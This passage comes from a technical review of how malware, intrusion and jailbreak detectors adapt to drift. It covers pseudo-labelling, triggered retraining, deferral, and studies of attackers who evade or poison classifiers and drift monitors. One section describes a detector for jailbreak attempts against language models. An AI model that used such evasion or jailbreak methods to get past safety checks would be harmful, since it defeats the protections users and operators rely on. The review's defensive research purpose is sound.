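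An improved version, DroidEvolver++, did not solve the problem. Its F1 was 0.42 when Alam and colleagues tested it on the 2013–2018 apps, lower than that of any of the three detectors they trained once and never updated. Another method that learns from its own labels, an adaptive random forest, ended up flagging 92% of the harmless files in a collection of Windows programs.

### ADAPT: different thresholds for harmless and malicious files

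A common safeguard is to keep a pseudo-label only if the detector is confident in it. ADAPT, a method proposed by Alam and colleagues, sets the confidence threshold separately for each class. On their two Android data sets, detectors were less confident about malware than about harmless apps, so a single high threshold would leave out most of the new malware that the detector needs to learn from. Alam and colleagues attribute the lower confidence to malware drifting more, but Kamol and colleagues, who compared the apps' features rather than detectors' confidence, found that harmless apps had changed more.

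Each month, ADAPT updates the threshold τ for each class with the formula

new τ = λμ + (1 − λ)τ,

where μ is the detector's average confidence in the files it has just assigned to that class, and λ, between 0 and 1, sets how far the threshold moves. Take a malware threshold of 0.70 and a λ of 0.5. If average confidence is 0.80, the new threshold is 0.75. If drift has reduced average confidence to 0.66, the new threshold is 0.68. ADAPT thus accepts weaker evidence at the time when the detector's labels are least reliable.

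The researchers accept this risk for malware but not for harmless apps. For XGBoost on the 2013–2018 apps, the best starting thresholds were 0.97 for harmless apps and 0.70 for malicious ones. Developers of harmless apps have no reason to imitate malware, but the researchers argue that evasive malware tends to resemble harmless software, so a low threshold for harmless apps would let it into the training set labelled as harmless.

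ADAPT then retrains on both the original labelled data and the pseudo-labelled data. It copies files, replaces some of each copy's features with values from other files of the same class, and adds the copy to the training data only if the detector still gives it the same label. It also adds blends of pairs of files, which make the detector less overconfident. The table gives results for XGBoost, including a version that Alam and colleagues retrained on true labels without these additions.

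| Test data | Never updated: false positives | Never updated: missed | ADAPT: false positives | ADAPT: missed | True labels: false positives | True labels: missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Android, 2020–2021 | 0.66% | 65.6% | 0.24% | 56.6% | 0.52% | 41.2% |
| Android, 2013–2018 | 0.97% | 42.7% | 2.26% | 22.2% | 0.67% | 17.6% |
| Windows, 2020 | 0.30% | 1.2% | 0.24% | 0.6% | 0.21% | 0.6% |
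| Windows, 2018 | 3.58% | 11.4% | 4.45% | 8.7% | 3.46% | 10.1% |
| PDF files, 2012 | 0.14% | 3.2% | 0.10% | 2.0% | 0.09% | 1.0% |

ADAPT reduced missed malware in every row of the table. On the 2013–2018 apps, it nearly halved the misses but more than doubled the false positive rate. Over the years, a growing share of the apps it pseudo-labelled as malware were harmless, especially after the fourth year. The same wrong labels did less harm to a neural network, where ADAPT cut the miss rate from 49.9% to 29.4% and the false positive rate from 1.67% to 0.81%.

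Pseudo-labels add less when the operator also has some true labels. With 50 analyst labels a month, ADAPT raised F1 from 0.813 to 0.817 on the 2020–2021 apps and from 0.887 to 0.894 on the older ones. On the older apps, it again reduced misses (from 15.8% to 9.6%) but increased false positives (from 0.36% to 0.79%). XGBoost missed 29.0% of the 2020–2021 malware with only 50 chosen labels a month, but 41.2% in the table above, where it had true labels for everything. More labels should not make a detector worse, so the two experiments, which the researchers tuned separately, are probably not directly comparable.

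### Pseudo-labels for network traffic

Mousavipour, Dimanchev and Ghaderi (2025), in *Shift Detection and Adaptation for Network Intrusion Detection*, apply pseudo-labels to a supervised detector of network attacks. They train an autoencoder on labelled traffic to make normal events similar to each other and different from attacks. They measure how similar each event is to the average normal event, once using the encoder's compressed version and once using the decoder's output. For each measurement, they fit one bell curve to the scores of normal training events and another to those of attacks. A new event gets the label whose curve is higher at its score.

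The encoder and decoder can disagree, so the method uses whichever separated the two classes better in training. It measures separation with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for two bell curves is

ln(σₙ/σₐ) + (σₐ² + (μₐ − μₙ)²) / (2σₙ²) − ½,

where μ and σ are means and standard deviations, and the subscripts n and a stand for normal events and attacks. Suppose the encoder gives normal events a mean similarity of 0.9 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and attacks a mean of 0.6 with a standard deviation of 0.1. The divergence is about 18.8. If the decoder's means are 0.9 and 0.7, both with a standard deviation of 0.1, its divergence is only 2, so the encoder supplies the labels.

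The curves describe old traffic, so the method can mislabel the new normal events that the detector most needs to learn from. For example, if a new office program produces normal events with an encoder similarity of 0.65, the method labels all of them as attacks, because 0.65 is five standard deviations from the old normal mean.

The rest of the system resembles OWAD but uses pseudo-labels instead of the analysts' labels. To limit forgetting, the system trains a copy of the model on the new data, with a penalty that keeps the copy's similarities between pairs of events close to the old model's.

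Mousavipour and colleagues report F1 scores up to 11.72% higher than OWAD's and up to 7.42% higher than those of SSF, which keeps a memory of representative samples. But the comparison with OWAD favours their system because it learned from labelled attacks, while OWAD learned only from normal data. They also measured F1 and overall accuracy instead of the share of attacks missed at a fixed false positive rate, so an operator can't tell how many false alarms to expect.

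One of the test sets, the 2019 traffic, also contained so few normal events that the researchers generated more by interpolating between real ones. About 98% of its normal events are synthetic. They then split the data into one part for updating and one for testing, so synthetic events derived from the same original could end up in both, which would make the test easier. The results on the Kyoto traffic, where they trained on data from 2007, updated on 2011 and tested up to 2014, are better evidence.

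### Pseudo-labels that worked: requests to language models

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to answer a request its safety training would normally make it refuse. In *JAILBREAKSOVERTIME*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) adapted a small language model into a supervised jailbreak detector. Their data contain about 3,900 jailbreak attempts and 19,650 harmless queries from February to December 2023. They first trained the detector on one month of human labels. It then labelled each week's queries itself, and they retrained it on all the data labelled so far.

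At a false positive rate of 0.1%, a detector trained only on the first month missed 4.2% of later jailbreaks. It missed 0.3% when retrained weekly on labels it had assigned itself, the same as when retrained with true labels for every query. The table shows how the miss rate depended on the initial labels and the retraining schedule.

| Human labels at the start | Retraining | False positive rate | Missed, never retrained | Missed, own labels | Missed, true labels |
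|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | Weekly | 0.1% | 4.2% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| One month | Weekly | 1% | 2.0% | 0.2% | 0.2% |
| One week | Weekly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 2.7% | 0.2% |
| One week | Monthly | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.4% | 0.2% |
| One week | Every two months | 0.3% | 4.5% | 4.5% | 0.4% |

With only a week of human labels, the detector made more labelling errors, and retraining it every two months on its own labels did not help at this false positive rate. At a false positive rate of 1%, retraining made the detector worse. It missed 2.0% of jailbreaks without retraining, 2.5% when retrained weekly on its own labels and 3.7% when retrained every two months.

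Piet and colleagues also tried to save computing time by retraining on only the half of the data the detector was least certain about. Starting from a month of human labels, this version missed 2.2% of jailbreaks at a 1% false positive rate, slightly more than the detector they never retrained. The detector's own labels for these samples are the most likely to be wrong, which is why analysts label them in active learning. Retraining on only these samples with pseudo-labels concentrates the errors in the training set.

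The method worked mainly because the jailbreaks changed slowly. After nine months, the fixed detector missed only about 5.5% of them, so almost all of its pseudo-labels would still have been right. By contrast, the Android detectors that Alam and colleagues did not retrain missed a third or more of the malware.

The sampling may have made the change look slower than it was. The researchers drew about 3,000 of the jailbreaks from just 76 distinct examples, weighted by each example's popularity at the time, so the detector met the same examples repeatedly. A false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to fewer than 20 harmless queries in the whole data set, so the threshold is hard to set precisely. The researchers also assumed that attackers were unaware of the detector or didn't adapt to it. They expect self-labelling to fail if an entirely new kind of jailbreak appears suddenly.

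### Retraining on a schedule or after an alarm

Frequent retraining kept the jailbreak detector's labels accurate, but each round costs money when analysts supply the labels. Triggered updating can reduce the number of rounds.

In *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026) compared the two schedules on the five largest malware families in the KronoDroid collection of Android apps. They sorted each family by date and split it into batches of 50 apps, 30 for training and 20 for testing. They trained the classifiers to distinguish one family from another.

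Their best monitor fits a one-class support vector machine to one batch and counts how many apps in later batches fall outside its boundary. It reports drift when the ratio of outliers to other apps changes by more than a set amount. For example, if five of 50 apps lie outside the boundary and then 15 of the next 50 do, the ratio rises from 5/45 (0.11) to 15/35 (0.43). With a limit of 0.2, this change of 0.32 would trigger retraining, and the monitor would draw a new boundary around the new batch.

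The researchers also tested a monitor based on clustering and one that applies a kernel test to neighbouring batches. The table gives average results for a neural network.

| Retraining | Accuracy | Retraining rounds saved |
|---|---|---|
| Never | 82.5% | All |
| Every batch | 96.7% | None |
| After an alarm, one-class support vector machine | 94.9% | About 65% |
| After an alarm, clustering | 94.8% | About 58% |
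| After an alarm, kernel test | 93.8% | About 69% |

Using the one-class monitor required about a third as many retraining rounds as constant retraining, but the error rate rose from 3.3% to 5.1%. That is a difference of less than two percentage points, but it means about 55% more errors. Berruz Chungata and colleagues measure the saving by the number of models trained, though the labels saved would probably be worth more to a security company.

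The experiment was much easier than real detection, though. It contained no harmless apps. The monitor saw only apps from one known family at a time, whereas an operator would first have to sort new files into families. The researchers also chose each classifier's settings using the test apps, and describe the results as an upper bound on performance. They also had labels for each batch as soon as it arrived. If analysts need weeks to label the files after an alarm, the detector keeps making errors in the meantime, and a monitor that waits for clear evidence of drift before raising the alarm delays retraining further.

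### Letting the detector defer

A detector can also decline to classify a file, which is known as rejection, and quarantine it until an analyst has checked it. This protects users in the meantime, and the analyst's label can then serve as training data.

Deferring hard cases improves a detector's score even if the detector doesn't improve. Suppose 100 of 1,000 apps are malicious, and the detector catches 60, misses 40 and raises 20 false alarms. Its F1 is 0.67. Now suppose it defers 50 apps: 20 that it would have missed, 10 that would have caused false alarms and 20 that it would have classified correctly, 10 of which are malicious. Its F1 on the remaining 950 is 0.77. A fair comparison therefore requires every method to defer the same number of apps.

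McFadden and colleagues' system, DRMD, learns when to defer through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and learns from numerical rewards. For each app, DRMD can choose "harmless", "malicious" or "defer". A correct classification earns a reward, and a wrong one brings a penalty of the same size. Both are ten times larger for malware, because malware makes up about 10% of the data, and both are larger for more recent apps.

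If an app from ten months after the start of the training data is malicious, DRMD gains 50 points for classifying it correctly and loses 50 for misclassifying it. If the app is harmless, DRMD gains or loses 5 points. When DRMD defers instead, it gains a tenth of that amount if its classification would have been wrong and loses ten times that amount if it would have been right. Deferring on the malicious app therefore gains 5 points or loses 500. The operator can also set a small fixed penalty for each deferral.

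Under these rewards, a system that maximised expected reward perfectly would never defer. If DRMD leans towards "harmless" but has doubts, switching to "malicious" always has a higher expected reward than deferring, however likely the app is to be malicious. The same is true of switching from "malicious" to "harmless". DRMD did defer in practice, so its training must have stopped short of maximising expected reward.

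In the abstract of the paper's published 2026 version, McFadden and colleagues report that DRMD raised the area under time over standard classifiers by an average of 0.087 without the option to defer and 0.109 with it. Individual results varied widely. In the paper's 2025 version, DRMD deferred about 53 apps a month when it used 10,000 detailed features of the 2022–2023 apps, and its area under time was 0.67, compared with 0.61 for a variant that could not defer. With 379 features, it deferred about 630 apps a month, roughly one in seven. A company that can review 80 samples a day would need about eight days to check them.

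Retraining only on deferred apps can also leave the detector with too few labels. On the apps from 2015 to 2018, with detailed features and the highest penalty for deferring, DRMD deferred about three apps a month. Retraining on these gave an area under time of 0.54, compared with 0.58 for the version that never deferred or retrained. McFadden and colleagues fixed this by adding other uncertain apps to the deferred ones until they reached a set number of labels. The score rose to 0.68 with 50 labels a month and to 0.72 with 400, but the best standard classifier scored 0.11 higher with the same number of labels.

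## Do adaptation methods work when attackers target them?

Most of the updating methods above were tested on recorded data, so attackers could not respond to them. Some researchers have instead tested adaptive systems against simulated attackers. These tests use supervised detectors, so their results apply more to retraining on labelled attacks than to anomaly detectors that learn from normal data. What the attackers know about the defence also varies widely between tests.

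### Hiding part of the detector

Predict-Detect, which Sethi and Kantardzic proposed in 2018, assumes that attackers will eventually evade the detector and is designed to signal when they do. It divides the features between two supervised models, a prediction model and a detection model, which both classify every sample. Users see only the prediction model's answers. Attackers who probe it learn nothing about which feature values the detection model classifies as legitimate, so the two models should disagree more often when an attack begins.

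To give both models informative features, the framework ranks the features by how well each separates malicious from legitimate samples, then assigns them alternately to the two models. Using only half the features lowers accuracy. On a collection of phishing websites, a linear classifier was 96.3% accurate with all the features, while the weaker of two classifiers with half the features each was 92.1% accurate, which more than doubled the error rate. On the NSL-KDD network attack dataset, accuracy fell only from 98.1% to 97.1%.

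To detect drift without labels, the framework keeps a running average D of the disagreement and updates it with each sample:

new D = λD + (1 − λ)d, where λ = (N − 1)/N.

Here d is 1 if the models disagree and 0 if they agree, and N sets how slowly the average changes. In the main experiments, the framework raises an alarm when D is more than three standard deviations from its usual level.

Suppose the models normally disagree on 4% of samples, the standard deviation is one percentage point and N is 500. The alarm then sounds at 7%. If an attack raises the disagreement to 50%, the average passes 7% after about 34 samples. But if attacks make up only 1% of the stream, they can raise the disagreement to about 5% at most, which is too little to trigger the alarm reliably.

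After an alarm, analysts label a batch of new samples. If accuracy has fallen significantly, the framework retrains both models on this batch. Otherwise it treats the alarm as false and discards the labels.

Sethi and Kantardzic tested the framework on simulated drift, in which an attacker probes the prediction model, sends samples that the model will probably accept with confidence, and starts again after the defender retrains the model. The table shows accuracy over five such attacks in a stream of 100,000 samples, half of them malicious.

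| Data | Never updated | MD3 | Predict-Detect, same feature split | Predict-Detect, new split after each attack | Every sample labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic | 55.1% | 54.9% | 87.7% | 90.5% | 94.8% |
| Mouse movements of people and bots | 54.8% | 54.9% | 96.5% | 96.8% | 97.6% |
| Phishing websites | 50.7% | 62.4% | 93.1% | 94.7% | 95.7% |
| Handwritten digits | 52.9% | 73.0% | 91.5% | 93.5% | 95.0% |

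Predict-Detect detected all of the attacks and needed labels for under 6% of the data on average, while MD3, an earlier monitor from the same researchers, missed most of them. The share of data that needed labels depends on how often the simulated attacker struck, because each alarm used 1,000 labels. Five attacks therefore required labels for 5% of the stream even without a false alarm, and twice as many attacks would have required about twice as many labels.

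Choosing a new split of the features after each attack raised accuracy by about two percentage points on average. But it also moves some hidden features into the prediction model, where an attacker can learn about them. The experiments don't include an attacker who combines knowledge from several attacks.

Disagreement between the models also helps analysts find attacks to label. In one synthetic stream, 5% of the samples were malicious and analysts could label only 25 samples after an alarm. When those 25 were chosen at random, about one was malicious, and the F1 score over the whole stream was 0.66. When up to half of them were chosen from samples on which the models disagreed, about 12 were malicious, and the F1 score was 0.84.

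The experiments drew legitimate samples from a fixed pool, so they can't show how often a harmless software update would trigger the alarm. Sethi and Kantardzic left attacks on the retraining and labelling steps to future work.

### A drift monitor designed to resist poisoning

In *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining*, from 2020, Korycki and Krawczyk try to make the drift monitor itself resistant to poisoning. They use a restricted Boltzmann machine, a neural network that learns a compressed description of recent samples and their labels. The monitor then reconstructs each new sample and its label from this description. The reconstruction error is

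R = √(Σ(xᵢ − x̃ᵢ)² + Σ(yₖ − ỹₖ)²),

where x and y are the original features and label, and x̃ and ỹ are the reconstructed ones. The monitor averages this error over batches of 25 to 100 samples and follows its trend. If the trend up to one batch no longer helps to predict the trend at the next, the monitor reports drift.

Two additions limit the effect of poisoned samples on the monitor's own training. The first reduces the influence of samples with extreme errors, and the second models noise separately and switches off inputs that appear noisy.

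To compare monitors, Korycki and Krawczyk introduce a measure called relative loss of robustness. If M₀ is a classifier's accuracy on clean data and M is its accuracy on poisoned data, the loss is

(M₀ − M) / M₀.

If accuracy falls from 90% to 72%, the loss is 0.2. The researchers combine the losses from several levels of poisoning into one score.

Lower scores are better by this formula, but the paper's results rank the highest scores as best. Some of these are above 0.9, which would mean the classifier had lost nearly all its accuracy. The scores therefore probably show the share of accuracy that remained, though the paper doesn't say so.

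The researchers simulated poisoning in 12 data streams. They either mislabelled a random 5% to 25% of the samples or inserted 10 to 100 false concepts of 250 samples each. Their monitor ranked first on every stream for both kinds of poisoning. On a stream of network intrusions, it scored 0.83 with wrong labels, compared with 0.69 for the best of five other monitors. With false concepts, it scored 0.76, compared with 0.47 for the best of the others.

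The false concepts hurt the other monitors more, although even 100 of them made up less than 1% of the 3.1 million samples in the intrusion stream. Limiting extreme errors helped most against wrong labels, and the noise model helped most against false concepts.

However, the simulated attacker didn't respond to the monitor, so the same samples would have received wrong labels whichever monitor was running. These experiments are therefore good evidence that the monitor can withstand corrupted data, but weaker evidence that it can withstand someone who knows how it identifies noise.

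Other monitors have weaknesses that an attacker might use. *Adversarial Attacks for Drift Detection* (Hinder, Vaquet and Hammer, 2024) shows that some streams can drift without commonly used detection schemes noticing. Two later studies tested intrusion detectors for internet-connected devices with EDDM, a monitor that tracks the distance between classification errors. In *Online AutoML* (2026), none of EDDM's alarms coincided with a sample that the attacker had mislabelled, so their timing wouldn't have helped an operator find the poisoned samples. The poisoning may still have affected the alarms, because poisoned data can do its damage later.

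*Evasion Attacks on Cost-Utility-Based Adversarial Training for Online AutoML in IoT Networks* (2026) reports that detectors trained on altered attacks had lower and less consistent accuracy, even though there were few alarms. It warns against treating fewer alarms as a sign of better adaptation.

### Evading a classifier and its drift monitor together

When malware gets past a classifier, a drift monitor may still flag it as unusual and send it to an analyst. In *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection*, Yang, Lie and Papernot (2026) therefore count an attack as successful only if the classifier accepts the malware and the monitor doesn't select it for review. They tested a neural-network classifier paired with one of two drift monitors, CADE or Transcendent. CADE measures distance from the centre of each class, while Transcendent, in this test, measures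 distance from a decision boundary.

The Windows classifier was trained on files from 2007 to September 2019, and the Android classifier on apps from 2019. The monitors then ranked 6,212 Windows files from November 2019 and 4,103 Android apps from February 2020 by drift. In most experiments, analysts could review the 500 most drifted samples, which is 8% of the Windows files and 12% of the Android apps. At 80 manual reviews a day, reviewing them all would take more than six days.

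The attacker can't inspect the classifier or the monitor, but knows 10% of the harmless and 10% of the malicious training samples. This is enough to train substitute models and test altered malware on them. The alterations must leave the malware working, so the attacker can change only 17 of the 2,381 Windows features. For Android, the researchers assumed that the attacker could add any of the 16,978 features.

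Attacks on the classifier alone generally worked better when the alterations were larger. When the attacker used a substitute classifier, relaxing the limit on alterations raised the success rate from 78% to 100% on Windows files and from 72% to 99% on Android apps.

When CADE was also running, making a large alteration even larger sometimes reduced the attacker's success. A large alteration can give malware a combination of features that no training sample has. The classifier may accept this malware because it lies far on the harmless side of the boundary. But CADE's autoencoder places it far from the centre of the harmless class, so CADE sends it to an analyst.

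Transcendent is less likely to flag this kind of oddity, because it treats files far from the decision boundary as a good fit. Large alterations developed on a substitute classifier therefore worked better against Transcendent than against CADE. On the Windows files, attacks worked much better when Transcendent used the classifier's own internal features rather than those of a separate autoencoder, because the separate model made it harder to fool the classifier and the monitor at the same time.

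Yang and colleagues also tested poisoning, in which an attacker gets harmless files with a hidden pattern into the defender's training data. Analysts correctly label the files as harmless, but the retrained classifier learns to accept malware that contains the same pattern. With a substitute classifier, 100 poisoned files, about 0.3% of the training data, were enough to get all the altered malware past the Windows classifier.

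When a monitor with an autoencoder was also running, adding more poisoned files sometimes lowered the attacker's success. To reconstruct each file accurately, the autoencoder must keep the poisoned files distinguishable from each other. They have little room near the centre of the harmless class, so the autoencoder moves them further out, along with malware that has the same pattern.

In one experiment with a small autoencoder, the average distance of the altered Windows malware from the harmless centre rose from 1.15 to 2.33 as the number of poisoned files increased from 100 to 1,000. With a larger autoencoder, it fell slightly, from 0.63 to 0.59. A defender therefore can't assume that using more poisoned files will always make an attack easier to detect.

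Attackers could also choose a smaller alteration or poison fewer files. The attacker's highest success rate therefore matters most to the defender, even if larger attacks would succeed less often. The study's attacker never targeted the classifier and monitor together. Other research from 2026 found that attackers who try to look inconspicuous can reduce the drift signal, although larger alterations increased both the attackers' success and the signal.

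The poisoning experiments favour the attacker because every new file added during retraining was poisoned, whereas in practice genuine new files would dilute the poison. They also favour the defender, because the analysts in them never make a mistake.

A defender can also filter new data before training on it. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) studied an attacker with partial knowledge of a malware detector that continually collects new training files. Poisoning significantly reduced the share of malware the detector caught. A filter made of several similar models removed up to 95.6% of the poisoned files while keeping most legitimate ones. At that rate, an attacker who needed 100 poisoned files in the training set would have to submit about 2,300, which may be feasible where anyone can upload files for free.

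### Hardening a detector that adapts every month

Adversarial training is a common defence against evasion. The defender alters malicious samples as an attacker would and trains the detector to recognise them. This is harder with a detector that keeps adapting, because protection learned from old malware may not carry over to new malware. *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?* (Li, Akil and Bertino, 2026) tested this with AdvDA, a supervised detector of Windows malware.

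AdvDA learns from many old labelled files and a few recent ones. One part of it learns to classify the files, while another tries to tell old files from recent ones. The training rewards features that are useful for classification but don't reveal a file's age. In simplified form, it minimises

L_old + λ₁L_recent + λ₂Ω,

where L_old and L_recent are the classification losses on old and recent files, and Ω measures how easily the other part can tell the two groups apart. The researchers set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 0.02.

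The old malware came from March to May 2024. From July to November, the researchers updated the detector each month with 500 labelled files from that month and tested it on the next month's files. Each month, 27% to 50% of malware families had not appeared the month before. The harmless files had no dates, so the experiment doesn't test how well the detector works when normal software changes.

The researchers considered two kinds of attacker. A white-box attacker knows everything about the model and can slightly alter the features it receives, without having to produce a working program. A black-box attacker sees only the detector's score for each file and has to change the program itself without breaking it.

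Without adversarial training, the white-box attacker evaded AdvDA every time and the black-box attacker succeeded in 12.9% of cases. Li and colleagues then trained versions of AdvDA on each kind of attack. The table's white-box results use the larger of two limits on the attacker's alterations.

| Adversarial training | White-box success | Black-box success | Malware caught without an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
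| None | 100% | 12.9% | 70.3% |
| White-box attacks, smaller alterations | 75.9% | 13.8% | 66.6% |
| White-box attacks, larger alterations | 12.1% | 10.2% | 57.5% |
| Black-box attacks on recent malware | 100% | 5.1% | 70.0% |
| Black-box attacks on old and recent malware | 100% | 3.2% | 31.3% |

Training the detector on one kind of attack did not protect it against the other. After training on black-box attacks, it was still completely exposed to white-box attacks. Black-box attacks succeeded 10.2% to 15.0% of the time against the six versions trained on white-box attacks, about as often as with no defence.

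Protection was also limited to the size of alteration used in training. The version trained on smaller alterations to both old and recent malware reduced the success rate of white-box attacks to 3.2% when the attacker kept to the same limit. When the attacker's limit was four times larger, the rate rose to 75.9%. Training on larger alterations helped, but the detector then caught less unaltered malware.

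Including old malware in adversarial training reduced the success rate of white-box attacks with smaller alterations from 28.6% to 3.2%. For black-box attacks, it reduced the rate only from 5.1% to 3.2% and made ordinary detection much worse. The researchers suggest that black-box alterations are specific to individual programs, so training on them does little to help the detector recognise other malware.

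A detector can therefore be poor even when attackers rarely succeed against it. If the measured attack success rates applied to all the malware each version normally catches, the undefended AdvDA would catch about 61% of malware during a black-box attack. The version with an attack success rate of 5.1% would catch about 66%, and the version with the lowest rate, 3.2%, would catch only about 30%.

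These figures are rough because the researchers measured attack success only on malware that all nine versions of the detector caught beforehand. This makes the comparison fair, but it skews the sample towards malware that is easy to detect. Depending on the month and the threshold, the test contained between 54 and 541 such files.

The undefended detector's resistance to black-box attacks may also not extend to other systems. AdvDA converts each program into an image and processes it with a network that the researchers say is insensitive to small local changes. The same attack succeeded more than 90% of the time against another malware detector. An attacker with more time or queries might also succeed more often against AdvDA.

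Li and colleagues suggest combining detectors trained on different attacks and flagging a file if any of them does. An attacker would have to evade all of them, but their false alarms would add up. If two detectors each wrongly flagged 1% of harmless files and made their errors independently, the combination would wrongly flag about 2%.

### Training against an attacker who keeps trying

Adversarial training usually prepares the detector for one round of attacks, but attackers can look for new weaknesses in the retrained detector. In *Adversarial Co-Evolution of Malware and Detection Models*, Jurečková, Jureček and colleagues (2026) repeat the attacks and retraining until the simulated attacker stops making progress.

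They describe it as a bilevel problem, in which the solution to one optimisation problem depends on the solution to another. The attacker chooses the alteration δ* that best evades the current detector. The defender chooses the detector's parameters θ to minimise the average loss

L(f_θ(x + δ*(θ)), y),

where x is a file, y is its correct label and f_θ is the detector. The alteration depends on θ because a different detector has different weaknesses.

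The researchers approximate the solution in rounds. In each round, the attacker alters the training malware to evade the detector, and the defender adds the versions that succeed to the training set, labelled as malware. The attacker then starts again from the original malware, with full access to the new detector. The table shows how often altered test malware evaded detection.

| Malware family | No adversarial training | One round | Repeated rounds |
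|---|---|---|---|
| Mokes | 95.83% | 6.25% | 0% |
| Strab | 77.36% | 45.28% | 1.89% |
| DCRat | 96.00% | 90.00% | 0% |

One round was nearly enough for Mokes but barely helped with DCRat, for which the attacker produced 155 successful files in each of three rounds before the detector withstood the attack. For Strab, the attacker produced 128, 118, 25, 99 and 1 successful files over five rounds. Stopping after the third round because the attacks seemed to be running out would have been too early.

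Repeated adversarial training also raised the average number of queries in a successful attack on the Strab detector from 31 to 3,118. This would matter if the operator limited queries, but an attacker with a copy of the detector could make as many as they liked.

Dalvi and colleagues' spam filter and spammer never settled into stable strategies, because the filter stopped detecting old tricks once they became rare. Jurečková and colleagues keep the files that evaded detection in every earlier round in the training set, so the attacker can't simply return to an old trick. This may be why their attacker and detector stabilised within a few rounds, although the attacker's limited set of possible alterations may also explain it.

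The near-zero evasion rates come from a narrow test. The researchers chose the three families because the attack tool worked well on them. For each family, they trained a separate random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, using 250 malicious and 250 harmless samples. The same tool produced the training and test attacks, so the results don't show whether the detectors would resist a different tool. Li and colleagues' results are a reason to doubt that they would.

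The test sets were also small. An evasion rate of 1.89% is one file in 53, and the other percentages fit sets of about 50 malicious files. Even if none of 50 malicious files evades detection, the true evasion rate could be almost 6% at 95% confidence. There were also too few harmless files to show whether the false positive rate would be low enough for everyday use.

The experiment had no natural drift either. The attacker kept altering the same collection of malware, and the harmless software didn't change. A company would have to repeat the process as new malware families and harmless programs appeared, and the stored attacks might become less useful over time.

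### How much the simulated attackers could do

The tests differ in whether the attacker knew the defence, could attack an updated version of it, and had to deal with other changes in the data.

| System tested | What the attacker could see | New attack after each update | Other drift in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predict-Detect | Answers of the prediction model | Yes | None |
| Korycki and Krawczyk's monitor | Nothing about the monitor | No | Yes |
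| Classifier with CADE or Transcendent | 10% of the training data | No | Limited |
| AdvDA with adversarial training | Everything, or only the score | Yes | New malware, but no dated harmless files |
| Repeated attacker-defender training | Everything | Yes | None |

Only the last two tests include an attacker who knows everything about the detector and attacks its updated versions. Their evasion rates range from 0% to 100%, depending on whether the defender trained on the right kind of attack. The AdvDA tests represent changes in malware more realistically, but their attacker cannot influence later training because the defender generates the altered files used for it.

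When Jurečková and colleagues repeatedly retrain a detector, the altered files do influence the next version, but the defender receives every altered file that evaded detection, correctly labelled. A real defender may never learn about these files, because uncertainty sampling skips files that the detector confidently accepts, and pseudo-labelling would mark them as harmless.

*More Is Never Less* (2026) describes a test in which attacks can affect which files analysts label. The test covers 30 months, from July 2022 to December 2024, with monthly active learning. In one setting, the attacker starts altering every malicious file in January 2022, and the altered versions replace the originals in the data available for labelling. The attacks can therefore influence the detector's next update as well as its current decisions.

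The test counts an attack as successful only if the detector would have caught the original file. Malware that the detector misses even without an attack lowers its F1 score instead. Both figures are needed to compare detectors. Suppose one detector catches 80 of 100 malicious files and an attacker gets 20 of those past it, a success rate of 25%. A second detector catches only 10, and the attacker gets one of those past it, a success rate of 10%. The second detector looks more robust, but it misses 91 malicious files in total, compared with 40 for the first.
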